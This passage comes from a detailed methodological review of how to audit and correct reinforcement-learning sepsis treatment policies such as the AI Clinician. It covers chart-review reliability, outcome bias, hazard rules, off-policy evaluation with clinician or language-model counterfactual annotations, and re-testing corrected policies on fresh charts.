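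*Protocol and Statistical Analysis Plan for the Vasopressin for Septic Shock* (Peltan, Groat and colleagues, 2025) describes VASSPR, a trial that addresses part of the question. It started in February 2024, a year before OVISS appeared, and its 13 hospitals in Utah and Idaho alternate each month between two strategies. In one, staff start vasopressin when other vasopressors reach the equivalent of 0.1 µg/kg/min of norepinephrine, and in the other they wait until 0.4. The main outcome is death within 28 days, and enrolment was due to end in July 2025.

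VASSPR can show whether an early start helps on average, but it tests two fixed thresholds, whereas the OVISS rule also depends on time, organ failure and lactate. A neutral result would not rule out the benefit that OVISS reported, an odds ratio of 0.81. The planners expected 33 percent mortality with the higher threshold, and about 2,050 patients would give them an 80 percent chance of detecting a drop of 5.4 percentage points. At that mortality, an odds ratio of 0.81 would mean a smaller drop of about 4.5 points.

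To test the rule itself, researchers would need to randomly assign patients or hospitals to care guided by its recommendations or to usual care. HospiMedica's *AI Helps Optimize Therapy Selection and Dosing for Septic Shock* reports that the OVISS researchers plan to introduce the model in real clinical settings. Unless they include a randomised comparison, doctors' choices about when to follow the model's advice could confound the results again.

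## How far reviewers' judgements can be trusted

Clinicians who read the same chart can disagree, and learning that the patient died may change a clinician's verdict. An audit therefore has to measure how often its reviewers agree with each other, how often they miss a real error and how often they report one that isn't there.

### Agreement beyond chance

Suppose two reviewers read the same 100 disagreement cases and decide whether the learned policy's recommendation was a serious error.

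| | Reviewer B: error | Reviewer B: no error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer A: error | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| Reviewer A: no error | 8 | 80 | 88 |
| Total | 14 | 86 | 100 |

They agree on 86 charts. But both answer "no error" most of the time, so they would often agree even if they handed out their verdicts at random. The agreement expected by chance is

pₑ = 0.12 × 0.14 + 0.88 × 0.86 = 0.774.

Cohen's kappa compares the agreement above chance with the most that was possible. If pₒ is the observed agreement,

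κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ) = (0.86 − 0.774) / (1 − 0.774) = 0.38.

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The low value fits the table, since at least one reviewer reported an error in 20 charts, but both did in only six of those.

Kappa also depends on how common errors are. Suppose each of two reviewers independently recognises 80 percent of real errors and wrongly reports an error in 10 percent of sound recommendations. If half of the recommendations are wrong, the two agree on 75 percent of charts and kappa is 0.49. If only 5 percent are wrong, they agree on 81 percent of charts, but kappa falls to 0.20. Because kappa can differ this much between equally skilled reviewers, an audit should also publish the full table of how the two reviewers' judgements matched and differed.

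### Knowing how the patient did

Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991), in *Effect of outcome on physician judgments of appropriateness of care*, asked 112 anaesthesiologists to judge the care in 21 cases where an anaesthetic had led to injury. The researchers wrote a second version of each case, changing only whether the injury was temporary or permanent, and divided the versions among the reviewers at random. The reviewers judged the same care more harshly when the injury was permanent.

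Telling reviewers to disregard the outcome may not help. In experiments by Baron and Hershey (1988), people judged medical decisions and gambles with all the information the decision maker had. They rated the thinking behind a decision as better when the result was good. Those who were asked said that outcomes should not count, but outcomes had still affected their ratings. In the gambles, people also rated a choice more highly when the rejected option turned out badly.

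Both effects could favour a learned policy. If researchers select deaths that the model predicts were preventable, every reviewer sees a bad outcome under the recorded care. The predicted recovery looks like a good result of the option not chosen, although it is only a model's output. A reviewer may therefore conclude that the doctors should have followed the policy, even if they would not have reached that view from the chart alone.

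Loyalty to colleagues can bias reviewers in the opposite direction. Rhee, Jones and colleagues (2019), in *Prevalence, Underlying Causes, and Preventability of Sepsis-Associated Mortality*, warn that reviewers may be reluctant to criticise care in their own hospital. These two biases may not cancel out.

### How many deaths reviewers call preventable

A 2001 study by Hayward and Hofer shows how much reviewers' judgements depend on the wording of the question. *Errors in the report on medical errors?* (2001) describes the study, in which 14 internists completed 383 reviews of 111 deaths at seven Veterans Affairs hospitals. According to California Healthline's *JAMA Study Refutes IOM Report Estimates of Medical Errors*, the reviewers judged that optimal care could have prevented 22.7 percent of the deaths, but that only 6 percent were probably or definitely preventable. The reviewers did not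 all agree on which deaths were preventable.

A commentary from the Anesthesia Patient Safety Foundation (APSF, 2001) objected that the reviewers may have wanted to find few errors, because high published estimates of deaths from medical error had by then angered many doctors. It also noted that 6 percent is close to the 8 percent in an earlier study. Reviewers can still disagree about individual patients when their totals are similar. In the invented table above, the two reviewers report errors in 12 and 14 percent of charts, but mostly in different charts.

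Rhee and colleagues carried out the most relevant study for sepsis. They drew a random sample of patients who had died in six American hospitals or been discharged from them to hospice care, and six clinicians reviewed the records of 568. Of these patients, 300 had sepsis. The reviewers rated each of these deaths on a six-point scale from definitely preventable to definitely not preventable, taking into account the patient's other illnesses, the goals of care and what the doctors could have known at the time.

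| Verdict on 300 deaths with sepsis | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Definitely or moderately likely preventable | 11 | 3.7% |
| Possibly preventable | 25 | 8.3% |
| Unlikely to be preventable, or not preventable | 264 | 88.0% |

The reviewers found some fault with the care in 68 cases, but in more than half of those they thought the patient would probably have died anyway.

At each of three sites, two reviewers independently read the first 30 records. The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which resembles kappa but can give partial credit when two ratings are close on a scale. For preventability, alpha was 0.60, 0.52 and 0.34. Reviewers at the two sites below 0.6 discussed their differences and read another 15 records, which raised alpha to 0.66 and 0.53. Reviewers agreed much more closely on whether sepsis had caused the death, with alpha reaching 1.0 at both sites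 after retraining.

Unreliable ratings can inflate the count of a rare event, as Rhee and colleagues note. Suppose 2 percent of deaths are truly preventable. If reviewers recognise 80 percent of these but also label 5 percent of the other deaths preventable, they will label 6.5 percent of all deaths preventable, more than three times the true rate.

### A policy that claims to save many patients

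The AI Clinician's estimated value implied at least 8 fewer deaths per 100 patients, in a test database where 16.4 percent died in hospital. If 12 percent of those deaths were preventable, as the reviewers' two upper categories suggest, perfect care would save about 2 patients in 100. If 3.7 percent were preventable, as the stricter count suggests, it would save fewer than 1 in 100.

The reviewers in Rhee and colleagues' study most often faulted treatments that a dosing policy doesn't control. The paper lists 42 major errors behind the 36 deaths that better care might have prevented. Most were late or unsuitable antibiotics, or delays in removing the source of infection by surgery or drainage. None was a wrong dose of fluid or vasopressor, although the researchers had told reviewers to look for delayed or inadequate fluid.

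However, the reviewers used the Surviving Sepsis Campaign guidelines as their standard of optimal care. If a patient died after receiving fluid and vasopressors as the guidelines advise, the reviewers had no reason to call the death preventable, even if some unknown dose would have saved the patient. For the same reason, doctors reviewing pneumonia deaths before penicillin would have judged many of them unavoidable. The 12 percent is therefore an estimate of how many deaths better use of known treatments could prevent, and a new treatment might prevent far more.

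The hospitals may also have been better than average. *Patient characteristics in sepsis-related deaths*, a Norwegian study, cites a comment by the physician Laura Evans that these hospitals followed sepsis guidelines much more closely than most do.

The patients' other diseases are a firmer reason for doubt, because they limit how much any dose can help. Rhee and colleagues found that 40 percent of patients who died with sepsis already met the criteria for hospice care on admission, most often because of advanced cancer. If dosing could not have saved these patients, a policy would have to prevent about 84 percent of the other deaths to halve mortality. The comparison is rough, since the study included patients outside intensive care and those discharged to hospice. Still, a policy's developers should be able to say which deaths it would prevent, and reviewers can check how many of those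 patients had a disease that would soon have killed them.

### Clinicians judging a learned sepsis policy

*Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* rebuilt the AI Clinician from MIMIC-IV and asked 24 intensive care clinicians to treat four real patients from that database while thinking aloud. Each case was set at a moment when the policy's recommendation differed from what doctors most often did for similar patients. Each clinician treated one patient without the policy's advice and the other three with the advice shown in increasing detail. They decided separately for fluid and vasopressor whether to start or increase the treatment, stop or reduce it, or leave it unchanged.

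Clinicians made the same choice as the policy in about 42 percent of decisions when its advice was on screen, and in 33 percent when it was not. Most of the agreement would therefore have occurred anyway, and the sample was too small to tell whether the advice caused the rest. Explaining the policy's reasoning made clinicians rate the policy as more useful but did not make them follow it more often.

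Seven clinicians never let the recommendations affect their decisions, and two accepted at least part of every recommendation. Three either accepted a recommendation in full or rejected it. The largest group, twelve clinicians, adjusted the recommendations, for example by accepting the vasopressor but adding fluid, or by agreeing with both drugs but starting one later. A form that asks reviewers only whether they accept the recommendation would not record most of what these twelve thought.

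Some objections concerned the policy's dose levels and time steps more than the treatment itself. One dose level was only 75 mL of fluid over four hours. A clinician who had never ordered so little compared it to "sprinkling water on her". Others would not commit to a risky treatment for four hours without checking its effect. Reviewers should be able to reject a dose or a time step without rejecting the choice of drug.

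A larger experiment suggests that doctors can improve on poor advice. Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, first evaluated an AI system on the records of 6,928 patients. Its recommendations improved on recorded care overall but did significantly worse in complex cases. They then gave 228 American critical care physicians six complex decisions. Those who saw simple recommendations chose the optimal treatment 56.3 percent of the time; they would have done so 31.8 percent of the time if they had always followed the advice. Physicians given less prescriptive advice chose it 42.9 percent of the time. The researchers think that a clear recommendation, even a weak one, made doctors reconsider their first assessment. These figures depend on the study's definition of optimal treatment, and doctors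 disagree about which treatment is optimal in sepsis.

In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, Festor, Nagendran and colleagues at Imperial College London (2025) measured how well doctors recognise dangerous advice. In a simulated ward with a mannequin, a paper chart and a researcher playing the nurse, 38 intensive care physicians each saw six patients with sepsis. The researchers invented the treatment recommendations rather than taking them from a learned policy. Four were safe and two were unsafe, with extreme under- or overdosing. The researchers asked each doctor whether to stop the recommendation if a machine were about to carry it out.

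The doctors stopped 83 percent of the unsafe recommendations and 29 percent of the safe ones. The 92 percent in the paper's abstract also includes doctors who asked for a senior opinion.

| | Stopped | Not stopped | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe recommendation | 63 | 13 | 76 |
| Safe recommendation | 44 | 108 | 152 |

The doctors' decisions matched the researchers' labels 75 percent of the time, with a kappa of 0.49. The labels are also open to question. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour*, a companion paper, reports that doctors who tried out the cases beforehand agreed with 93 percent of the labels.

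If an audit knows how often its reviewers make each kind of mistake, it can correct the error rate that they report:

true rate = (reported rate − false alarm rate) / (detection rate − false alarm rate).

Suppose reviewers with the Imperial doctors' error rates report a serious error in 35 percent of disagreement cases. The corrected rate is (0.35 − 0.29) / (0.83 − 0.29), or about 11 percent. If they had reported 29 percent, the corrected rate would be zero. Reviewers who read charts without time pressure will have different error rates, and a real policy's mistakes may be harder to spot than extreme doses. Each audit has to measure its own reviewers' error rates, for instance by including some charts with deliberately dangerous recommendations and some with recommendations that a separate panel considers sound.

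Doctors changed their prescription in 46 percent of the Imperial trials after seeing the advice, so a reviewer who sees the recommendation first may never form an independent view. For one unsafe recommendation, a scripted nurse tried to persuade each doctor to change their decision. Only two of the 38 did, both of them junior, but that is enough reason to have reviewers record their verdicts before they confer.

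Eye-tracking glasses recorded where nineteen of the doctors looked. These doctors looked at the AI screen more often when its advice was unsafe, but did not return to the patient's chart or monitor to find out what was wrong. A review form can counter this habit with a field for the chart entry that supports each verdict.

### What the chart leaves out

Eleven of the 24 clinicians in *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* said they would want to examine the patient before deciding. They mentioned ultrasound and the leg raise, in which a clinician lifts the patient's legs so that blood flows back to the heart. If the circulation improves, the patient will probably benefit from more fluid. Some also wanted to see how ill the patient looked. One said a single good bedside measurement would be more reliable than any information the policy had.

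Doctors do not always write down such findings, and the progress notes that Zhang and colleagues read gave no reasons for specific treatments. Suppose a doctor gave fluid instead of a vasopressor because a leg raise had shown that fluid would help, but never recorded the test. Neither the policy nor the reviewer would know about the result, so the reviewer may side with the policy. Rhee and colleagues had a similar problem judging whether staff had recognised sepsis promptly, because records don't fully show what a patient looked like at the time.

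Reviewers need the option to answer "cannot tell", and the audit should report how often they use it. If the stay is recent, researchers can ask the treating doctor, preferably before anyone knows the outcome.

### Whether review only rewards agreement

A more basic objection is that clinicians will approve whatever resembles their own practice. If so, they would approve a policy that copied doctors and reject one that improved on them.

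Reviewers may judge a policy's recommendations by whether they match usual practice. Eight of the 24 clinicians expected the policy to reproduce the guidelines, and one rejected early vasopressors because "We never jump straight to vasopressors". Another dropped a plan to restart a vasopressor after a chart showed that few doctors had done so in similar cases. Festor and colleagues accept that critics could call their labels subjective, since they designed the unsafe recommendations to look inappropriate to most clinicians.

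*Evaluating AI-based comprehensive clinical decision support for sepsis and ARDS* (Angeli Gazola, Bishop and colleagues, 2025) describes a planned "Clinician Turing Test" that treats resemblance to human care as a sign of safety. In the test, 350 clinicians would see treatment plans for patients with sepsis and severe lung injury and judge whether each came from an AI system or a real doctor. A system that passes is unlikely to recommend anything bizarre, but it may still reproduce doctors' mistakes, and a system that improves on doctors may fail because its plans look different from theirs. The study's secondary questions, about whether each plan is safe and appropriate, are more useful for judging a policy meant to do better than doctors.

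But reviewers can also reject a recommendation for reasons unrelated to custom. Ji and colleagues objected to more fluid for the woman recovering from heart surgery because her notes described fluid in her lungs. Anyone can check that fact, and it would count against the recommendation even if most doctors gave fluid in such cases. An audit can separate objections like this from "nobody does this", treating checkable objections as evidence of error and passing objections from custom on for the tests of support, confounding and mechanism described earlier.

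Clinicians also find fault with ordinary care, as Rhee and colleagues' reviewers did in 23 percent of deaths with sepsis. One patient in *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* was a 63-year-old woman with low blood pressure. Her own doctors had increased the vasopressor, while the policy recommended more fluid. Most of the senior doctors who saw her case without any advice also chose more fluid. Only a few doctors judged each case without advice, but their choice shows that a policy can agree with clinical opinion and still differ from recorded care.

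Reviewers judge unusual recommendations more fairly in a blinded comparison. In *Artificial intelligence-based diagnostic decision support for primary care of older adults*, ten clinicians each reviewed 80 patient visits. For every visit, they saw a list of diagnoses and orders from one of two models or from the real clinician, without knowing which. The researchers counted the items that reviewers disagreed with or found missing. Including real care shows how often reviewers object even to what doctors actually did. If they reject 35 percent of a policy's recommendations but also 30 percent of the doctors' choices, the policy looks only slightly worse.

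If all reviewers share a mistaken belief about treatment, blinding won't correct it, and they will reject real improvements that conflict with it. A chart review can find harms that clinicians know how to recognise, but a new treatment that contradicts accepted practice needs to be tested in a trial.

### A review protocol

The following procedure addresses the errors described above, and most of it requires only careful preparation of the charts.

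1. Write the questions and the permitted answers before anyone opens a chart. Define a serious error, include "cannot tell", and ask about each drug, its dose and its timing separately.
2. Prepare each chart up to the moment of the decision. Remove later notes, the discharge summary and anything else that reveals how the stay ended.
3. Ask the reviewer to write down a treatment plan before seeing any recommendation.
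4. Show the recorded treatment and the policy's recommendation in the same format and random order, without saying which is which. Include some cases where the two agree and some with known answers.
5. Have two clinicians from outside the hospital review each case independently. They should cite the evidence in the chart for every verdict and must not discuss the case until both have submitted their answers.
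6. Reveal the outcome and the rest of the chart, then ask a second set of questions about why the patient recovered or died. Keep the first answers unchanged.
7. Report the full table of agreement, kappa, the share of "cannot tell" answers and the verdicts before and after discussion. If a third reviewer settles disputes, report how many there were.

The first set of questions should separate whether a treatment was acceptable from whether it would have changed the outcome, because doctors' answers to the two can conflict. RAND's *Appropriateness of Care* describes a study of surgery to clear a narrowed neck artery. Experts rated how appropriate the operation was for 45 types of patient and estimated the outcomes with and without it. Appropriateness calculated from these estimates had a significant positive correlation with the direct ratings for only two of eight physicians.

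Requiring two reviewers to agree that a recommendation is wrong reduces false alarms but can miss more real errors. Suppose each reviewer recognises 80 percent of real errors and raises a false alarm in 10 percent of sound cases. If 5 percent of recommendations are wrong, a single reviewer's reports of error are right only 30 percent of the time. Errors that both report are real 77 percent of the time, but requiring both reports misses 36 percent of real errors. An audit looking for dangerous errors should therefore follow up every case that either reviewer flags. The figures for two reviewers assume that they make mistakes independently, which is optimistic for doctors with similar training.

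Reviewers cannot explain a death if the outcome is hidden from them. However, AHRQ PSNet, a patient safety site run by a US government agency, advises hiding the outcome from anyone classifying a diagnostic mistake and having an independent panel assess the process of care. A reviewer who saw the lung cancer patient's chart only up to the first disagreement could judge whether the recommended dose was reasonable at that point, but could not know why he died or whether any dose would have mattered.

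Reviewers judge the decision before they are told the outcome and asked about the death. If a reviewer changes the verdict on the decision after learning the outcome, auditors can measure the change and check whether a new medical fact justified it. Blinding may also fail, because a reviewer can often guess that a very ill patient died or recognise the policy's plan by its odd doses. Asking reviewers to guess the outcome and the source of each plan will show how often blinding failed.

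### Language models as chart readers

If every chart has to be read carefully twice, an audit can cover only a few dozen patients. A language model might extend it to thousands. Its safest use would be to find facts such as the date of a decision for comfort care, a recent operation or a tumour mentioned only in a scan report, and to quote the relevant passage so that a clinician could check each one in seconds.

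Judging whether a recommendation would have harmed the patient is harder to delegate to a model. The full chart includes the outcome, so researchers should test the model for outcome bias by changing the recorded outcome and checking whether its judgement of the same care changes. The model may also have learned current practice from medical texts, in which case it too might favour recommendations that conform to that practice. Festor and colleagues warn that generative AI can present invented statements as confidently as true ones.

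A model's agreement with clinicians is informative only when compared with the clinicians' agreement with one another. If two doctors reach a kappa of 0.5 on a question, a model that reaches 0.5 with each of them may agree with them as well as a third doctor would. The model could still share their mistakes, so it also needs testing on charts with known answers.

Even an imperfect model could save clinicians much reading. The invented audit of 10,000 patients included 4,800 disagreement cases that no selection rule had flagged, with an estimated 160 serious errors among them. If a model detected 90 percent of these errors and wrongly flagged 5 percent of the other cases, it would select 376 charts, of which 144 contained a serious error. Clinicians would then find an error in more than one in three of the charts they read, instead of one in thirty. They would still have to read a random sample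 of the charts the model did not select, to estimate how many errors it had missed.

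## Using the findings to correct the policy and test it again

Reviewers judge one patient at a time, but correcting a policy changes its advice for every patient in the same situation. Developers can turn a reviewer's objection into a rule and penalise the policy for breaking it. They can also redesign the study that produced the policy, or use clinicians' predictions as data when estimating the policy's value. Any of these corrections can create new errors, so the corrected policy needs its own audit.

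### Hazard rules

Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022) wrote such rules for the AI Clinician in *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*. They used expert opinion and the medical literature to define four decisions that looked dangerous, two that gave too little treatment and two that gave too much. They then counted how often clinicians had made these decisions in MIMIC-III. In the table, MAP is mean arterial pressure and CVP is central venous pressure, a rough guide to how full the circulation is (both in mm Hg).

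| Situation | Hazardous decision | Times the situation occurred | Times clinicians made the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAP below 55 | No vasopressor and at most 20 mL of fluid an hour | 29,089 | 15,630 (53.7%) |
| MAP above 95 | Vasopressor above 0.65 µg/kg/min | 118,869 | 2,986 (2.5%) |
| MAP 55 or less, CVP 5 or less | No fluid | 661 | 356 (53.9%) |
| MAP 75 or more, CVP 15 or more, over 10 litres of fluid accumulated | More than 240 mL of fluid an hour | 9,409 | 3,517 (37.4%) |

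The paper reports that clinicians made 21,489 hazardous decisions out of 984,269, or 2.2 percent, but the four rows add up to 22,489, which is 1,000 more. A decision that breaks two rules would be counted twice, but the two low-pressure rules can share at most 356 decisions. One of the figures is therefore wrong unless clinicians gave very high doses of both drugs at high blood pressure in at least 644 decisions.

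The original AI Clinician made 20,079 hazardous recommendations on the same data. The researchers subtracted 30 points from the reward wherever a recorded decision broke a rule, and retrained the policy. The new version made 18,929 hazardous recommendations, 12 percent fewer than the clinicians but only 6 percent fewer than the original policy.

Blocking the four decisions would have removed all of them. A penalty is weaker because the policy can accept it in exchange for a higher estimated chance of survival. If survival still earned +100 and death −100, a 30-point penalty would equal a 15-percentage-point change in the chance of survival. The policy would still choose a hazardous dose wherever the estimated gain from the records was larger than that, and a few patients who survived by chance can produce such an estimate. Grouping patients into states may also limit the penalty's effect,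 because a group that mixes pressures above and below 55 gets a single recommendation.

A block is safe only if the rule is right for every patient it covers. The first row of the table, which contains nearly three-quarters of the clinicians' hazardous decisions, gives reason to doubt that the rule is right for all of them. The researchers found that low SOFA scores, low lactate and no sedation predicted these decisions. They suggest that doctors may have tolerated low blood pressure in patients who were otherwise fairly well. They also think some dying patients remained in the data despite attempts to exclude them.

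Only chart review could show how many of the 15,630 decisions were real omissions. Reviewers could pick 100 of these patients at random, take one decision from each, and sort the decisions into deliberate tolerance, comfort care, false readings and neglect. That would estimate each share to within about 10 percentage points. If deliberate tolerance proved common and justified, the penalty would be teaching the policy to treat people who didn't need it. The retrained policy did recommend low vasopressor doses more often. The rule on high pressure has exceptions too, since doctors may deliberately raise blood pressure after some kinds of bleeding around the brain.

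The rules also cover only the hazards that someone thought of. None would have flagged the AI Clinician's advice for the woman recovering from heart surgery. Her recommended 848 mL over four hours is 212 mL an hour, and 0.13 µg/kg/min of vasopressor is far below the limit. Festor and colleagues list giving fluid to patients with heart failure or fluid in the lungs as a hazard still to be added. Because they trained and tested the new policy on the same four rules, the lower count shows that the penalty had some effect, but not that patients would be safer.

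### What values of 99.5 and 90 would mean

The researchers also estimated the value of each policy. The original policy scored 99.5, the retrained version 90 and the clinicians 0. They concluded that the safety rules had reduced performance only slightly. The main text does not give the final reward or the discount factor, so the table uses assumed values from the AI Clinician's original settings, which were rewards of +100 and −100 and a discount factor of 0.99.

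| Policy | Estimated value | Implied mortality without the discount | What the value requires with the discount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original AI Clinician | 99.5 | 0.25% | No deaths, and stays of about half a step |
| Retrained policy | 90 | 5%, or less if it incurs penalties | Almost no deaths, and stays of about 10 steps or less |
| Clinicians | 0 | 50% | 50% mortality |

About one in five of the AI Clinician's Boston patients died, so the clinicians' value should be near 50 on this scale. Changing the scale does not make the figures plausible. If a death scored −400, a value of 0 would fit a mortality of 20 percent, but 99.5 would mean one death per 1,000 patients. Different doses of two familiar treatments could not plausibly lower mortality that far.

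The fall from 99.5 to 90 is also uninformative, because one 30-point penalty for every three patients would account for it without any change in survival. Festor and colleagues acknowledge that the penalties alone should lower the new policy's value. To find out whether a safety rule lowers survival, researchers would have to score both policies on survival alone, using an estimator that gives believable values for recorded care.

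### Changing the study's design

Correcting some errors requires a different study, for example one with new variables or shorter time steps. Jia, Lawton and colleagues (2021), in *Safety-Driven Design of Machine Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, redesigned a published sepsis policy to prevent sudden changes in vasopressor dose. They had identified this hazard by mapping out how doctors would use the system.

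Adding variables spreads the same patients over more states. In Oberst and Sontag's simulation, two extra variables multiplied the number of states by ten, and the policy still did worse than recorded care. After adding a variable, developers need to recount the patients behind each recommendation and check that doctors knew its value when they chose the treatment.

Changing the policy's goal can also introduce bias. Suppose 100 patients receive a treatment and 30 die, 15 of them after doctors switched to comfort care because the treatment was failing. Leaving those 15 out lowers the apparent mortality from 30 percent to 18 percent (15 of 85). The policy would then favour the treatment because half of the deaths were missing from the data. It is safer to exclude only patients whose goals of care were already limited when treatment began, and to report the results with and without patients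 whose care was limited later.

Developers can also limit how far the policy may depart from recorded care. A standard way is to choose, in each state, the action probabilities π that maximise

Σ π(a | s) Q(s, a) − α Σ π(a | s) log [π(a | s) / π_b(a | s)],

where both sums run over the possible actions. The first sum is the expected value of the policy's choices. The second measures how much those choices differ from the doctors', and α sets the price of differing. The solution is

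π(a | s) = π_b(a | s) × exp(Q(s, a) / α) / Z(s),

where Z(s) makes the probabilities add up to 1. The doctors' own habits are the starting point, and a treatment becomes more likely as its estimated value rises. A treatment that doctors never gave keeps a probability of zero.

The recommendation for the woman after heart surgery illustrates the effect. Doctors gave the rare treatment 6 times and all 6 patients survived, so a simple estimate of its value is 100. They gave the common treatment 161 times and 92 percent of patients survived, so its estimated value is about 84.

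| α | How many times as likely the policy is to choose the rare treatment as the common one |
|---|---|
| 2 | 120 |
| 5 | 0.94 |
| 20 | 0.08 |
| Very large | 0.04 (as in recorded care) |

Above about 4.9, the policy favors the common treatment. The AI Clinician's minimum of five observations did not exclude the rare one, whereas this limit requires a larger apparent benefit the rarer a treatment is. The limit also keeps importance weights smaller, because the policy's probabilities stay closer to the doctors'.

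The limit applies equally to harmful and useful departures from what doctors usually do. A large α protects patients from treatments that look good only by chance in a small sample, but it also preserves any mistake that most doctors make. The limit doesn't remove confounding either, because the estimated value of a common treatment can still be badly biased. Developers should choose α before the final audit, because if they adjust it until reviewers stop objecting, the policy may end up just copying the doctors.

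### Clinicians' predictions as data

Besides raising objections, clinicians who review the policy can predict the likely result of a treatment that the patient did not receive. Researchers can use this prediction, called a counterfactual annotation, in off-policy evaluation. Tang and Wiens (2023), in *Counterfactual-Augmented Importance Sampling for Semi-Offline Policy Evaluation*, worked out how to do so without distorting the estimate.

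Adding each annotation to the data as another patient can bias the estimated survival rate. Suppose half of all patients are mildly ill and survive whatever the treatment, and the other half are severely ill and die whatever the treatment. Every policy then has a survival rate of 50 percent. If the data contain one patient of each kind and a clinician annotates only the mild case, the extra record makes mild cases look twice as common as severe ones. The estimated survival rate under a new policy can then be two-thirds.

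Tang and Wiens instead divide one patient's weight between the real result and the annotations. For a single decision with every alternative annotated and equal weights, a patient contributes

π_e(a | s) × r + Σ π_e(ã | s) × g(ã),

where a is the treatment given, r the real result, ã any other treatment and g(ã) its annotation. If the policy always recommends one action, this becomes very simple. The estimate uses the real result when the doctors followed the recommendation, and the clinician's prediction when they did not. The invented man with pneumonia, whom importance sampling discarded, would count again, but through a clinician's guess about early norepinephrine and not through his actual recovery.

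A long stay is harder to annotate because the clinician has to predict what would happen if the patient received the alternative treatment now and the learned policy's treatments for the rest of the stay. Tang and Wiens concede that this may be impossible in practice, so they also tested annotations that assume the patient receives usual care after the alternative treatment, with and without a correction computed from a model.

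The data came from Oberst and Sontag's sepsis simulator, in 50 datasets of 1,000 patients each. The table gives the typical error in a policy's estimated value (on a scale from −1 to 1) and how often the estimate correctly showed whether the policy was better or worse than recorded care.

| Method | Typical error | Correct verdicts | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Importance sampling without annotations | 0.113 | 76.5% | 77 |
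| Annotations added as extra patients | 0.128 | 50.0% | 207 |
| Weighted, with ideal annotations | 0.013 | 95.7% | 994 |
| Weighted, annotations assume usual care afterwards | 0.070 | 86.8% | 994 |
| The same, corrected with a model | 0.028 | 90.1% | 994 |

The improvement is large, but the simulator supplied the annotations and no clinician took part. The effective sample size of 994 out of 1,000 also lacks its usual meaning because it counts predictions as observed results, so it is a poor guide to how many real patients support the estimate. Even with one recommended action per step, annotating the AI Clinician's 17,083 admissions at about 14 steps each could also require up to 240,000 predictions. Tang and Wiens suggest fitting a model to a smaller set of annotations and using it to fill in the rest.

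### When the predictions are wrong

Random errors in the annotations did little harm in the simulator, because they tend to average out. An error that all the clinicians share does not. For a single decision with equal weights, Tang and Wiens's formula implies that the bias is the average, over the policy's choices, of

(1 − π_b(a | s)) × ε(s, a),

where ε is the annotators' average error. If doctors follow the recommendation 40 percent of the time and annotators overestimate survival by 10 percentage points, the estimate is 6 points too high. If doctors follow it 5 percent of the time, it is 9.5 points too high.

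Mandyam, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *CANDOR*, found a way to limit the damage. They use annotations only to train the model that predicts results, then correct that model with real patients, as in the doubly robust estimator:

V̂ = (1/N) Σ [R̂⁺(s, π_e) + (π_e(a | s) / π_b(a | s)) × (r − R̂⁺(s, a))].

Here R̂⁺ is the model trained on both real results and annotations. Suppose 80 percent of patients survive on a recommended drug, but the annotations have led the model to predict 90 percent. Patients who received the drug then do 10 points worse than predicted, on average, and the second term subtracts those 10 points. The researchers proved that the estimate stays unbiased no matter how wrong the annotations are. They also found that two estimators that put annotations into the correction term could do worse than ignoring the annotations.

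The proof covers only single decisions. It requires correct probabilities for the doctors' choices and some chance that doctors gave each recommended treatment. If very few patients received the treatment, the correction depends on those few and becomes as unstable as ordinary importance sampling. If no patients received it, the records can't be used to correct errors in the clinicians' predictions. These predictions add most where records are scarce, which is also where mistakes in them are hardest to detect from the records.

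More annotations can also make an estimate worse. Xiang, Eshragh and colleagues (2026), in *Budgeted Multi-Source Counterfactual Annotation for Off-Policy Evaluation*, analysed which ones are worth paying for with this estimator. Considering one treatment in one state by itself, a first annotation does no harm if

ε² ≤ (1 − π_b) × [(n + 1)σ² / n − Δ],

where n is the number of real patients who received the treatment, σ² is the variance of their results and Δ is the extra variance of the annotations. Take six patients on a treatment that doctors choose 1 percent of the time, with a true survival rate of 80 percent and no extra variance. The first annotation then helps even if annotators are off by 43 percentage points on average, because six patients provide so little information. But if they are off by 20 points, the paper's formulas put the best number of annotations at three, and twelve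 or more would be worse than none.

Xiang and colleagues also devised a method for spending a fixed budget across treatments and annotators. Compared with using no annotations, it modestly reduced the mean squared error in single-decision problems, by 21 percent in a simulated clinical problem and 11 percent in an educational one annotated by language models.

Language models could supply annotations more cheaply than clinicians. *APRIL* (Mandyam, Limaye and colleagues, 2025) used five models to predict a patient's blood potassium or sodium after a different dose, then scored each prediction by how close it was to the normal range. The annotations usually improved the estimates when the policy differed greatly from recorded care, though adding more eventually stopped helping. When the policy was almost identical to recorded care, there was little error to reduce. A blood level a few hours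 after a dose is much easier to predict than survival from sepsis, so the closest equivalent in sepsis would be predicting blood pressure an hour after a change in vasopressor.

The researchers first tested the language models on treatments that patients had actually received and whose outcomes were known. An audit could test clinicians the same way, by hiding the outcomes and asking for predictions. Good results would still be weaker evidence about rare treatments, because clinicians have little experience with them. Annotations also reflect current medical opinion, so the estimate does too. If clinicians wrongly believe that early vasopressors are harmful, their predictions will lower the estimated value of a policy that recommends them, and the estimate may look like independent evidence against the policy.

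### Why the corrected policy needs fresh charts

Suppose a policy has 750 equally common states and gives bad advice in 225 of them, or 30 percent. Reviewers read one chart from each of 30 states and find nine errors, which the developers correct. On the same 30 charts, the new version has no errors. But it still gives bad advice in 216 states, or 28.8 percent, so reviewers who read 30 new charts should expect to find about nine errors again.

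The old charts become even less informative if developers try many versions. Suppose 20 versions all have a true error rate of 20 percent and make their errors independently. The chance that at least one makes no more than two errors on the same 30 charts is 60 percent. The developers could then report an error rate of 7 percent or less without having improved anything. Real versions resemble each other, which reduces this effect but does not remove it.

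Repeated repair also fits a policy to its reviewers' preferences. If the same two doctors dislike starting vasopressors early, each round of corrections will make the policy more cautious, and their approval will rise whether or not patients would benefit. A new audit should therefore follow these steps:

1. Before the first review, set aside a group of patients whom nobody will use for learning, repair or choosing between versions.
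2. Fix the policy, including every rule and limit, before opening those charts.
3. Draw new cases from the corrected policy's own disagreements with recorded care. Add a random sample of cases where the correction changed the advice, since new harms are most likely there.
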